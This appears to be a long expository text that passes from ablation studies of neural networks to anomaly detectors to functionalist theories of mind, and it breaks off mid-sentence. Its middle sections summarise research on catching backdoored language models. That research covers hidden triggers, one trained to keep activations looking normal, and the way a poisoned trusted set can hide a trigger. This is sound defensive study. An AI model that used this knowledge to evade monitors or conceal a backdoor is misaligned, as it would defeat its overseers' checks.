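*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) tested the effect of setting massive activations to fixed values. It reports perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. On Wikipedia text, setting the activations to zero made one model's perplexity infinite and raised another's to 5,729. Setting them to their average values (mean ablation) hardly affected performance, with perplexities of 5.47 and 4.88. The models need these activations, but only as constants, so an engineer who used only mean ablation would have missed their importance.

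*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why constants are enough. After the network rescales its activations, tokens with massive activations look nearly alike, and many attention heads attend to them by default. In each of the seven models examined, more than 98% of the vocabulary produces a massive activation at the start of a text. The exceptions are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings barely changed during training. Massive activations are therefore normal in this position, and a missing one suggests that training was incomplete.

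Sun and colleagues also revised the 2024 account by training new models with different designs. One change to how the network rescales its activations reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92, while perplexity barely changed, from 10.1 to 10.0. The earlier ablations showed that the trained models depended on massive activations, but a network can learn the same task without them.

Individual weights can be just as important. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) zeroed the "super weights" that earlier researchers had located in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, equivalent to guessing among 42,024 equally likely tokens. Its score on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, since a model that can no longer write may still be able to rank four given answers. In five other models, zeroing weights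 chosen by size alone had no measurable effect. A very large weight may therefore be essential or unimportant, and its size doesn't show that it is damaged.

### Components with backups

A small ablation effect doesn't show that a component is useless, because another component may be doing the same job. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, studied this with networks he had constructed himself, so he knew what each of their 24 components did:

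| Role | Components | Designed result of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | Removing one has a large effect |
| Redundant | 3 pairs | Removing one has little effect, but removing both has a large one |
| Complementary | 3 pairs | Removing either ends the pair's whole contribution |
| Replaceable, with a standby duplicate | 2 pairs | Removing the active one has a large effect, and substituting the duplicate repairs it |
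| Peripheral | 3 | Removing one has little effect |
| Neutral | 2 | Removing one has no effect |

Tomaszewski measured an ablation's effect, C, by how much it changed the network's output probabilities, relative to how much they normally varied. For components i and j, he defined the interaction as

J = C(both) − C(i) − C(j)

Suppose removing either component of a redundant pair has an effect of 0.01, and removing both has an effect of 0.30. J, the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, is then 0.28, and testing the components separately would miss nearly all of their importance. If the pair is instead complementary, and removing one or both has an effect of 0.20, J is −0.20.

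In each of 20 networks, he ablated every component alone, along with 56 of the 276 possible pairs, and tried eight substitutions. A program then learned from these results to predict the effects of ablations not yet carried out. Single ablations identified the critical components perfectly, as did simpler measures such as weight size. Adding the effects of two single ablations also predicted the effect of ablating both components well for most pairs, with an average error of 0.004, because most pairs hardly interact. The error was 0.054 on pairs chosen because their members interact. The program recognised 58 of the 60 redundant pairs as having a positive interaction, but it predicted the sign of the interaction correctly for only 18.3% of the complementary pairs.

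Another experiment compared ways to choose which of six pairs of components to switch off with the least harm, scored from 0 for the best available choice to 1 for the worst. When redundancy mattered, adding the two components' separate effects scored 0.33, while the program scored 0.01. On ordinary choices, adding separate effects did better, with 0.006 against 0.21. Testing components one at a time therefore works well for most components in these networks but is unreliable for those with backups.

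The standby duplicates are the clearest case of an idle component that works. Ablating a duplicate should change nothing as long as its partner is active. An engineer has to remove the partner and put the duplicate in its place to find out whether the duplicate works. Tomaszewski designed these duplicates himself, so his results don't show how common they are in networks that learned their own organisation.

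*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that the effects of changing components one at a time need not predict the effect of changing them together. It finds such a mismatch in GPT-2 small, among the components that choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Backups would produce this kind of mismatch, but so could other interactions.

An engineer can also look for backup components by copying a component's value from a run on one input into a run on another. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, distinguishes tests of whether a component is necessary for a result from tests of whether it is sufficient. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the two kinds of test can disagree completely when components are redundant.

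For example, suppose a network answers yes when a score is above zero, and two components each add −0.5 to the score on one input and +1 on another. On the first input, the score is −1 and the answer is no. Ablating either component raises the score only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same and neither component is necessary for it. Copying in either component's value from the other input raises the score to 0.5, which is sufficient to change the answer to yes.

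Setting the unit's output by hand could help when there is no text in the rare script to test with. If the engineer set the rare unit to 2 during an English passage and the network began to favour characters of the script, the later layers could evidently still use the unit's output. The test wouldn't show whether the script still activates the unit, and it would put the network into an odd state, as other replacements can.

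### Which effect the component ought to have

Activity counts show when a component is active, while ablation and copying show what effect it has, but a component can have several effects. In the largest OPT model, the detector for "weather" promotes likely next words such as "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather" itself. Over 80% of the token detectors suppress their own tokens. Voita and colleagues interpret this suppression as removing the current word to make room for the next. That is plausible, but it relies on knowing that the network's task is to predict the next word. Ablating the detector would remove both effects without showing whether either was a by-product. Whether an effect is good or bad also depends on which answers the engineer counts as correct, as with the planted trigger.

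A result of zero is just as hard to interpret, because ablating either the scrambled unit or an intact unit that responds only to recipes has almost no effect on the rare script. He and colleagues distinguish what a system should do, including what counts as success or failure, from how its parts produce its behaviour. They find that interpretability research has concentrated on the parts. To conclude that only the scrambled unit has failed, an engineer needs other evidence that it should respond to the script, such as its training history or an intact copy.

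## Detecting damage and abnormal processing from activation statistics

Ablation requires a separate experiment for each component, and the engineer must still find out what the component should do. Automatic detectors are meant to avoid both tasks. An engineer records a network's activations while the network is working well, and software raises an alarm when later activations look different. These detectors apply the purely statistical account, because whatever the recordings contain counts as normal.

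### Values outside the usual range

The simplest detectors look for values that are too large. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) studies hardware faults in chips that run neural networks and proposes treating unusual activations as symptoms of a fault. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) reports that this detector detected 99.5% of the faults that would have corrupted the output. But it had a false-positive rate of over 30%, and correcting an error meant running the program again.

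Chen and colleagues' own method, Ranger, corrects values without repeating anything:

1. Run the network on a sample of its training data and record the smallest and largest activations in each layer.
2. Use these as limits, and replace any later activation beyond a limit with the limit itself.
3. Apply the same limits to any following step that only selects, averages or rearranges the activations, since such a step can't properly produce a larger value.

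The third step stops errors from spreading. Suppose a layer's activations never exceed 10, and a fault in the operation after it turns a 2 into 1,026. If the next limit is 1,000, clipping still leaves an error of 998. A limit of 10 right after the fault reduces the error to 8, which the rest of the network can often tolerate.

The researchers tested eight networks, six that classified images and two that predicted a car's steering angle from pictures of the road. They flipped one random bit at a time in the results of the networks' calculations. Ranger reduced the share of flips that changed a classifier's answer from 14.92% to 0.44%. The rate of serious steering errors fell from 24.98% to 0.49% in one steering network, but only from 20.42% to 7.35% in the other, whose final step magnified small errors. The researchers tested only momentary errors, not corrupted weights, and left out faults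 in the last layer, where clipping doesn't help.

When one classifier processed 50,000 new images without faults, its activations exceeded the limits on only 5. Clipping the out-of-range values did no harm, but replacing them with zero made the network misclassify three of the five images, so the values were unusual but useful, like the massive activations that language models need. Tighter limits catch more faults but interfere more with normal operation. In a retrained steering network, moving the limit from the largest recorded value to the 99.9th percentile cut the rate of errors above 120 degrees from 2.23% to 0.27%. It also raised the average error without faults from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees.

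A range check can't detect the scrambled unit, because its activations are no larger than before. The unit's main failure is staying at zero on the script, and zero is within any sensible range. A range check could also disable the rare unit, which is intact. If an engineer set a separate limit for each unit, using text on which the rare unit was never active, its upper limit would be zero, and clipping would keep it at zero even on tokens it should respond to. Ranger's limits apply to a whole layer, so they wouldn't clip the rare unit as long as some other unit in the layer had reached the same value when the limits were set.

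### The same output for a different reason

A network can also produce an ordinary output through processing that should worry its users. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for such cases by checking whether the network produced an output in the same way as it did on a trusted set of examples. Paul Christiano proposed it in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which describes work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what information a model has but may not report.

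Christiano imagines a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. It might predict the same image of a diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will replace it with a fake. He suggests collecting cases in which the diamond stays, finding out what in the model produces the prediction, and checking whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction in each new case. This is a check for abnormal processing, which may occur on ordinary inputs and be absent on unusual ones.

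Christiano explains the model's predictions mechanistically, in terms of the weights and the inputs. He argues that the weights are enough to explain what the model does, whatever training produced them. He therefore sets aside what he calls the teleological explanation, the easy one, that people trained the model to match reality and real diamonds stay where they are. His method therefore needs no record of training, but it also excludes evidence that training shaped a rarely used component for a purpose.

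He admitted that he had no adequate definition of an explanation. Most experiments since then have used a simpler substitute, the distance between a network's activations on a new input and those on the trusted set.

### Measuring the distance

A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of activations on the new input, and μ is the list of their averages over the trusted set. Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. (The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix.) For two units, the formula becomes

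D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − r²)

where each z is the number of standard deviations between a unit's activation and its average, and r is the correlation between the units.

Suppose both units have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 on the trusted set, and their correlation is 0.8:

| | First unit | Second unit | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 7 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Input B | 7 | 3 | 6.3 |

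Checking each unit's range separately would treat the two inputs alike, because every activation is two standard deviations from its average. A distance measure that accounts for the correlation between the units places input B three times as far from the average as the other input, because the units normally rise and fall together but move in opposite directions in input B.

Rarely active units are harder. Take a trusted set with the usual mixture of text, in which the rare unit has an activation of 2 on about 1.05 in 10,000 tokens and is otherwise at zero. Its average is 0.00021 and its standard deviation about 0.0205. For this unit alone, the distances are:

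activation of 2: (2 − 0.00021) ÷ 0.0205 ≈ 98

activation of 0: 0.00021 ÷ 0.0205 ≈ 0.01

The scrambled unit is active equally often in every script, so its distances are the same across scripts. A detector based on these distances would flag the rare unit for responding correctly to its script but miss the scrambled unit, whose activity does not depend on the script.

A second unit that responds to the same script would help distinguish a failure from a correct response. If the two units' correlation is 0.95, the distance from the average is about 99 when both respond and about 313 when only one does. But both distances are so large that a threshold chosen for ordinary text would trigger an alarm either way.

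### "Quirky" language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B that they had fine-tuned to process questions in two ways. The training used sets of questions about arithmetic, city populations, science and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names in an "Alice" group, and to use a faulty rule if it contained one of 16 names in a "Bob" group. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer.

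The trusted set contained only easy questions with Alice-type names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used other names from both groups. A good detector therefore had to accept harder Alice-type examples with unfamiliar names, while flagging Bob-type ones.

The researchers mainly scored two kinds of measurement, activations and attributions. An attribution estimates how much ablating an attention head would shift the model between "Yes" and "No". They reported results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

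Using Mahalanobis distance on activations, the average AUROC was 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. On attributions, it was 0.827 and 0.639. These averages conceal large differences between subjects. Averaged over detectors, some of the results were:

| Questions | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
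| Science | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The detectors failed on science questions because Llama never properly learned the faulty rule for them, so there was little to detect. Llama did learn to treat the two groups differently on populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did no better than guessing. Johnston and colleagues conclude that simple methods may work as weak detectors, but that nobody should assume they will work on a new task without testing them on it.

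One of their detectors counts the features that are active on a test input but were never active on the trusted set, which comes very close to treating rare use as a fault. For example, an intact feature for Arabic script would raise this count on its first use if the trusted set contained no Arabic. The detector's results correlated at 0.99 with those of Mahalanobis distance on activations, and its average AUROC on Llama, 0.737, was almost the same.

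In an earlier version of the datasets, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every abnormal one used Bob, so a detector could succeed just by detecting the unfamiliar name. With more names, detection on Mistral became worse or stayed the same for every subject except modular addition. Some of the earlier success therefore probably came from the change of name rather than a change in how the model produced its answer.

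### Nudging the weights

Activations aren't the only evidence of how a network processes an input. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use influence functions, which measure how strongly a model's behaviour on two examples depends on the same weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Make many slightly altered versions of the trained network.
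2. Record each version's loss on every trusted example and on the new input, measured against the original network's own answer.
3. Calculate how closely the losses on the new input and on each trusted example rise and fall together.
4. Flag the new input if these correlations are low overall.

Suppose the loss on a trusted example changes by 2, −1, 1 and −2 hundredths of a nat over four altered versions. If the loss on a new input changes by 4, −2, 2 and −4, the correlation is 1, and the two probably rely on much the same weights. If it changes by 1, 2, −2 and −1, the correlation is 0, and the new answer probably has a different source.

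Keenan and colleagues mainly tested this on models deliberately trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger. For image models, they scored each defence by how much it reduced successful attacks, with a penalty for lost accuracy on clean images. Doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.928, and the best of seven earlier defences averaged 0.833. For the detectors that check individual inputs, including their own, they chose whichever threshold gave the best score, so a defender who had to choose in advance would do worse. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the averages were much closer, at 0.63 and 0.59.

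The advantage was larger on language models. The table gives the AUROC for three kinds of trigger in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google:

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Influence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, after the most training | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Dependent on the context | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to leave activations looking normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

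The researchers' method took about 12 seconds to check one input on Gemma, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. They suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs only on the inputs it flags.

These results support the idea that separate mechanisms leave separate traces, even when someone has tried to hide them. However, a planted trigger works as trained, so detecting one differs from detecting damage. Neither this study nor the one on quirky models tested corrupted weights.

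### New inputs that look abnormal

An alarm means that an input's processing differs from processing on the trusted set. It may differ because a component is damaged, because someone trained in a hidden behaviour, or because the trusted set lacks that kind of input. Christiano recognised this difficulty in 2022. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, but in a new case a thief tries and a clever defence stops him. The diamond is safe for a reason that is absent from the trusted cases, so the detector may flag the defence as readily as it would flag a fake diamond.

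He also identified a problem directly relevant to rare use. A few bad cases may slip into the trusted set, so he uses ε for the largest share of the behaviour they could account for. Any group of mechanisms that explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour might then be the complete set of good mechanisms, so the detector flags a new case if even one such group fails to explain it.

Suppose the behaviour is correct prediction, and the rare unit accounts for 1 in 10,000 correct predictions. The other mechanisms together explain the remaining 99.99%. If ε is 1 in 1,000, a group must explain 99.9% to qualify, so the other mechanisms qualify without the rare unit, and the detector flags the unit's correct responses. If ε is 1 in 100,000, a group must explain 99.999%, so the other mechanisms don't qualify without the rare unit. The people who assemble the trusted set must therefore keep bad cases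 rarer than the rarest legitimate use they want to protect. Christiano thought such false alarms would be mild and manageable, and worried more about the clever defence.

For that case, Christiano suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defence works, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is there. A thief who takes it has to fake each reading separately. A detector could therefore check whether the two readings have an immediate common cause. The idea is promising because it tests more than whether the processing is familiar, but Christiano had mostly put it aside until he had a better account of explanation. It also depends on someone choosing sensors that reveal what matters.

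The quirky models come closest to a direct test, because the normal test examples were also new. Detectors often separated these from the abnormal examples in arithmetic, but they did badly with Mistral on science, where over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy questions and "false" in the hard ones. A detector could easily register that reversal as a change in processing, but this can't fully explain the poor results, because Mistral's detectors did well on the population questions, which had a similar reversal.

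Keenan and colleagues also tried their method on EleutherAI's quirky arithmetic models. These models add correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice, but when it contains Bob they add one to the first digit of the sum, so that 12 + 14 makes 36. The method separated the two cases perfectly. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, so the result doesn't show that the method can ignore harmless novelty.

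In a more informative experiment, they gave an image classifier with a hidden trigger four kinds of input: clean images, images containing the trigger, images subtly altered to cause a mistake, and photographs of house numbers, which it had never learned to classify. They then drew a map that placed inputs close together if their losses rose and fell together. The house numbers formed groups of their own, far from the other kinds, and the images with the trigger were largely separate from clean images of the same class.

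So harmless new inputs needn't look like triggered ones, although both are far from the trusted set. An engineer could examine a few members of each group and decide which group to worry about. But this was a picture of one model's behaviour, and the researchers didn't measure how often inputs were sorted correctly. In a separate benchmark, they counted flagging unfamiliar images as a success for a version of their method, which is reasonable for detecting anything new but not for finding damage.

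### How many alarms are right

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose 1 case in 10,000 is corrupt, and a detector catches 90% of corrupt cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million cases, the expected numbers are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The share of alarms that are right is

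90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9%. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 sound case in 11,000. Keenan and colleagues mention setting a threshold that would flag 5% of trusted examples. If a detector flagged 5% of sound cases and still caught 90% of the corrupt ones, fewer than 0.2% of its alarms would be right.

A second detector could help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real faults and only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so about 45% of the remaining alarms would be real faults. But the detectors may make the same mistakes if neither one's trusted set includes the rare script, and both may then flag all 100 of its tokens in the million. That would add about 100 false alarms and reduce the share of real faults to about 29%.

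How much false alarms matter depends on the response to them. Repeating 1% of calculations to check for hardware errors takes little extra compute, but removing a component after each alarm would seriously damage the network. A corrupted weight may affect the processing of many inputs, so evidence from several inputs is better than evidence from one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, an earlier account of the work on quirky models, reports better detection from scoring whole batches of test data. But a batch of text in the rare script would look unusual even if every component were intact.

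### Who vouches for the trusted set

A detector doesn't need a theory of what components are for, but someone has to choose its trusted examples. Keenan and colleagues write that the set of these examples "serves to define" normal behaviour, and that users must trust the mechanisms behind the outputs as well as the outputs themselves. Correct answers aren't enough for that. The image model that identified fish by fishermen's fingers could give thousands of correct answers, and a detector built on them would treat attention to fingers as normal.

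The researchers tested what happens when the trusted set contains the wrong examples. On one image model, replacing 5% of the trusted examples with images containing the hidden trigger reduced the AUROC of one version of their method from 0.997 to 0.878. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference. A behaviour looks more normal the more often it appears in the trusted set, so someone who planted a trigger and could also choose the trusted set would have a good chance of hiding it.

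Even with well-chosen examples, a detector will treat a fault as normal if the engineer records the trusted activations from a copy of the network with the same fault. Using a version saved before the corruption would avoid this, but the engineer would need to know the files' history to identify it. In *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring*, Carranza, Pai and colleagues (2023) propose monitoring models for "permissible" processing and acknowledge that the concept needs a much more precise definition. Statistics can measure how far processing departs from an example, but not whether the example was permissible.

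To protect rare uses, an engineer can include more of them among the trusted tokens than users normally send. If half the trusted tokens were in the rare script, the rare unit's average activation would be 0.95 and its standard deviation about 1. An activation of 2 would then be about 1 standard deviation from the average instead of 98, even though the unit had not changed.

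## Damaged and idle components in functionalist theories of mind

An engineer who chooses the wrong examples of normal processing gets false alarms and misses faults, but for a functionalist, whether a creature is in pain can depend on the choice of what counts as normal.

Functionalists define pain by what it does, roughly as the state that injury causes and that makes whoever has it wince and want relief. To avoid using one mental word to define another, they borrow a method from the logician Frank Ramsey. They write out a whole psychological theory, replace each mental term with a variable, and claim that there are states related as the theory describes.

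A functionalist theory of mind consists largely of claims of the form "if the system is in this state and receives this input, it enters that state". Koons and Pruss point out that on the weakest reading, such a claim is true of anything that never receives the input. The moon would then have a human-level mind that never gets to think about anything. Stronger readings, about what a system would do or is likely to do, run into the problem of injury, so the theory needs an account of normal operation.

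### Mad pain and Martian pain

David Lewis's *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980) illustrates the problem with a madman and a Martian. The madman is a human whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. The Martian feels pain when we would and reacts as we do, but the state responsible is the inflation of cavities in his feet. Lewis wanted a theory on which both are in pain, but defining pain as whatever plays the usual role in the individual excludes the madman, and defining it as a type of human brain state excludes the Martian.

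*David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, sets out Lewis's solution, which is that an individual is in pain if he is in the state that plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. A population is a better candidate if it is ours, since "pain" is our word; if the individual belongs to it; if he isn't exceptional in it; and if it is a natural kind, such as a species.

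| Individual and population | Ours | He belongs to it | He isn't exceptional in it | Natural kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Martian, among Martians | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary Martian, among humans | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Mad human, among humans | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mad human, among mad humans | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In both cases, the population that gives the verdict Lewis wanted satisfies three of the four considerations, and its rival satisfies two. For a mad Martian, though, humans, Martians and mad Martians each satisfy two, so someone has to decide which considerations matter most. A defender of Lewis could accept that there is sometimes no fact about whether a creature is in pain.

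The title of Schwitzgebel's post suggests a worse problem. Suppose the population includes only living people, and a disaster kills everyone except a few madmen. The madmen's state now typically causes finger-snapping, so it no longer plays the role of pain in their population, although nothing inside them has changed. Lewis could include the dead in the population, but would then have to decide how far back to go.

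Lewis's theory implies that how the madman feels depends on other people. He can't avoid this by saying that the population only determines what we should call the state, because he insists in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* that a theory of which states are pain is also a theory of how they feel.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, says that if a man called Karl were the only one of his kind, it would be right to work out his beliefs and desires from the physical facts about him alone. This exception for unique minds is natural, but if Karl were injured, there would be no population in which he could count as atypical.

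### Bombs that never go off

The philosopher Derek Shiller has a different objection to defining minds by what they are likely to do. *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"*, a commentary on his paper, describes an ordinary person standing next to a bomb that has a high chance of exploding each millisecond. Tiny vibrations in the air determine whether it explodes. By luck it never does, and the person seems conscious throughout.

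Suppose the chance of an explosion is 90% in each millisecond, and that without the bomb the bystander's brain would have a 99% chance of moving from one particular state to the next. With the bomb there, the chance is

0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099

Being vaporised by the bomb is by far the most likely outcome for this brain. If the brain's probable transitions define its functional organisation, the bomb has already destroyed that organisation, even though it has not yet physically affected the brain.

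(A reader of the commentary suggests looking at shorter intervals. At this rate, the chance of surviving a single microsecond is about 99.8%, so over intervals that short the brain will probably carry on as usual. This helps if a functionalist can describe a mind in such tiny steps. Pain's tendency to make someone look for aspirin takes much longer to show itself.)

Functionalists could try to define the brain's organisation so that the bomb doesn't count. Shiller finds a difficulty with each obvious way of doing it:

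- They could leave out all external forces, but brains depend on some of them, such as pressure.
- They could leave out only destructive forces. But the bomb could be replaced by a device that will probably stimulate the bystander's visual cortex with a magnetic field, which would change its organisation without destroying it.
- They could hold fixed the forces that are actually acting, since an unexploded bomb exerts none of the force of an explosion. But a system that works only because the forces on it vary would then generally not be conscious.
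- They could say that the brain keeps its dispositions and that the bomb only threatens to stop them from showing. They would then need a theory of when a disposition is blocked and when it is gone, which is much the same problem again.
- They could leave out abnormal forces, but they would have to say what makes a force abnormal. If the answer is population statistics or evolutionary history, an atom-for-atom duplicate of a conscious person might not be conscious, because of what happened to other individuals far away or long ago.

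The commentator prefers to give up the assumption behind all of these, that a mental state depends partly on what a system would do in other circumstances. Perhaps it depends only on the causal relations that actually hold among the system's states. The bomb changes only what the system would do in other circumstances. Functionalists have usually required both the actual causal relations and the right behavior in other circumstances, because otherwise it is too easy to find a sequence of states in a wall that matches the steps of a computer program. The commentator replies that a wall and a laptop running Microsoft Word also differ greatly in their actual causal relations.

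Shiller also notes that people in sport, traffic and combat face many events that could have changed what their brains did next but didn't, and that we have no reason to think their experiences flickered. This evidence is weaker for the second case, in which the bombs are inside the brain, one at each synapse. Ordinary life never disrupts a brain's internal probabilities so severely, so the intuition that the victim stays conscious deserves less trust.

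Appealing to actual causal relations seems the right way to handle the bomb, which does nothing, but it helps much less with the madman. His pain causes finger-snapping and doesn't cause avoidance, so a theory based only on actual effects gives no reason to call it pain. An idle part raises a question about effects that didn't happen, but a damaged part may have the wrong effects, and a functionalist needs some account of normal operation to say that they are wrong.

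Interpretationism, another functionalist option mentioned in the commentary, holds that people have whichever experiences make the simplest and most rational sense of their functional states. The bystander's behaviour makes the same sense with or without the bomb. But an interpreter trying to make sense of the madman as rational would have little reason to assign him pain.

### Normality that depends on evolution

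Koons and Pruss object to using evolutionary history for the same purpose. Their first example is an early vertebrate called Sim, in whom a mutation produces the first neural structures of the kind responsible for consciousness. On a historical account, these structures have no function until they have helped Sim reproduce. So Sim isn't conscious but its offspring are, even though they may have the same structures and behave the same way. Koons and Pruss find this implausible, and it also implies that becoming conscious made no difference to what the animals did.

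This is the same problem as the bacterium with a new ability to digest sugar, but it matters more when the ability is feeling pain. A biologist might not mind waiting a generation before saying that the bacterium's ability has a function. It is much harder to believe that an animal feels nothing when its offspring, with the same brain, feel pain.

Koons and Pruss's second example is set on a planet otherwise like Earth, where every organism jumps to a distant region just before it dies and leaves a fake corpse. Nothing in this region, the Great Grazing Ground, can affect anything outside it. In one version, the organisms die as soon as they arrive. In another, aliens rescue them, and they and their descendants live and breed there for ever. Koons and Pruss argue that there is no natural selection in the second version, because no organism ever dies or stops reproducing. On an evolutionary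 account, the animals still on the planet would then have no minds because of what the aliens did, even though the aliens cannot affect them.

Selected effects theorists have a fairly good reply based on Garson's definition of a population, which depends on how members affect one another's use of a common resource. Zebras in the Great Grazing Ground no longer eat the planet's grass, so they have left the population, much as if they had died. Striped zebras still leave more offspring on the planet than plain ones do, so on this definition selection has continued there regardless of what the aliens do. The reply doesn't help with Sim, whose structures have no history of selection on any definition.

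A forward-looking theory would avoid the problem with Sim. It could define a structure's function as whatever makes the structure likely to help the animal survive and reproduce from now on. But Koons and Pruss ask which environment determines what is likely. If it is the normal environment, and an environment is normal only when members of the species tend to reproduce in it, the definition is circular. If it is the animal's actual environment, people could tell that their surroundings were still normal simply by noticing that they still had minds, which is absurd.

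They also reject the intentions of makers and users as the general standard. Intentions can set the standard for a hammer, but if every mind needed a maker who intended it to work in a certain way, the maker's mind would need an earlier maker, and so on without end. Shared social rules would lead to the same regress, and sharks presumably have minds without following any such rules.

### Duplicates without a history

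Philosophers usually call the duplicate Swampman. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. Swampman walks and talks as Davidson did, but his parts have no ancestors and have never undergone selection. On the selected-effect account, they therefore have no functions and can't malfunction. If the lightning had copied a man with a damaged retina, the copy would see just as badly, but on this account his retina would not be malfunctioning.

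Millikan accepts that Swampman has no functions and, since she explains belief by functions, that he has no beliefs. Neander compared him to a cow that came together by chance. Biologists classify animals by descent, so they wouldn't count it as a cow, however much it looked like one. David Papineau defends the selected-effect account by comparing it to the discovery that water is H₂O. We can imagine something else that looks and tastes like water, but that is no objection to the chemists' finding. If the account is a similar discovery about what beliefs actually are, an imaginary creature can't refute it.

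These replies are reasonable for functions and perhaps for beliefs. Pain is harder, because we are inclined to think Swampman would feel it if he burnt his hand. A defender could use selection to explain only what mental states are about and leave feeling to another theory, but a functionalist who relied on selection to define pain couldn't do this.

Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, makes much the same distinction. He imagines a laptop that forms by chance in empty space, identical atom for atom to one running Windows. It may not be a computer running Windows, just as marks that formed there by chance wouldn't be the works of Shakespeare. But if a human brain formed by chance in the state of someone enjoying apple pie, he thinks its surroundings and history should matter less to whether it was conscious.

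Fisher (2007), in *Why Nothing Mental is Just in the Head*, disputes the assumption that a duplicate must feel the same. He compares a human with an alien from a place called Pulse World, appealing to their environments and histories as well as their behaviour. He argues that no mental feature, including how an experience feels, depends only on what is in the head at the time. If he is right, Shiller's objection is much weaker, because every theory of mind would have to accept dependence on distant facts.

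### Natures and abnormal minds

Koons and Pruss propose a standard, taken from Aristotle, that is neither statistical nor historical. A thing is supposed to produce effect E in circumstances C if its nature includes a power to do so, and that power is directed at E even when something prevents E from occurring. On this account, an injured person's nature still includes the powers of a healthy person, and Sim can be conscious from the start. An idle manipulator or an unexploded bomb does not change anyone's nature.

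A thing might have one power to produce E in C and another to produce something incompatible. Koons and Pruss allow that it would then be bound to fail at one of the things it was supposed to do. They also accept that most naturalists won't recognise their theory as naturalism, and that it isn't physicalist in the usual sense, because these powers are more than the physical states of a thing's particles. Their account gives the verdicts they want, but it gives a neurologist no way to find out what a silent piece of tissue has the power to do, other than studying its structure, its history or other brains.

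Pruss (2015) also raises a problem for this view in *Computational functionalism and cognitive malfunction*. People often remain conscious in the same respects in which their minds go wrong, from small slips in arithmetic to psychosis. He considers the theory that a person's mental state depends on the inputs she has received and the function she has computed from them, where a function is a mathematical rule that assigns an output to each input.

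Suppose a patient always adds one too many, so that when someone asks her for 7 + 5 she answers 13. We would like to say that she computed x + y + 1. But 2x − 1 also gives 13 when x is 7, as do infinitely many other rules, so her answer doesn't determine which of them she computed. There are two obvious ways to choose:

- We could ask what she would have answered to other questions. But a surgeon might have fitted her with a device that would blow her up if she received any other question, and this wouldn't change what she is thinking now.
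- We could ask what she should have answered to other questions. But she should have added correctly, so this picks out x + y, the rule she isn't following.

Pruss thinks a functionalist who accepts norms has more resources than one who doesn't, but he sees no clear answer for either. Tucker's distinction between what a device computes and what it should compute offers an answer. The patient's internal organisation might embody x + y + 1 even though she should be computing x + y. This works only if we can describe that organisation without relying on what she would do with the surgeon's device in place, which brings back the problem of the bomb.

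### Disabling a part that is not in use

In 1994 Michael Antony argued that a mental state doesn't need its functional role at all. Bartlett, in *Against the necessity of functional roles for conscious experience*, revives the argument and tries to repair it. It concerns a man called Sam:

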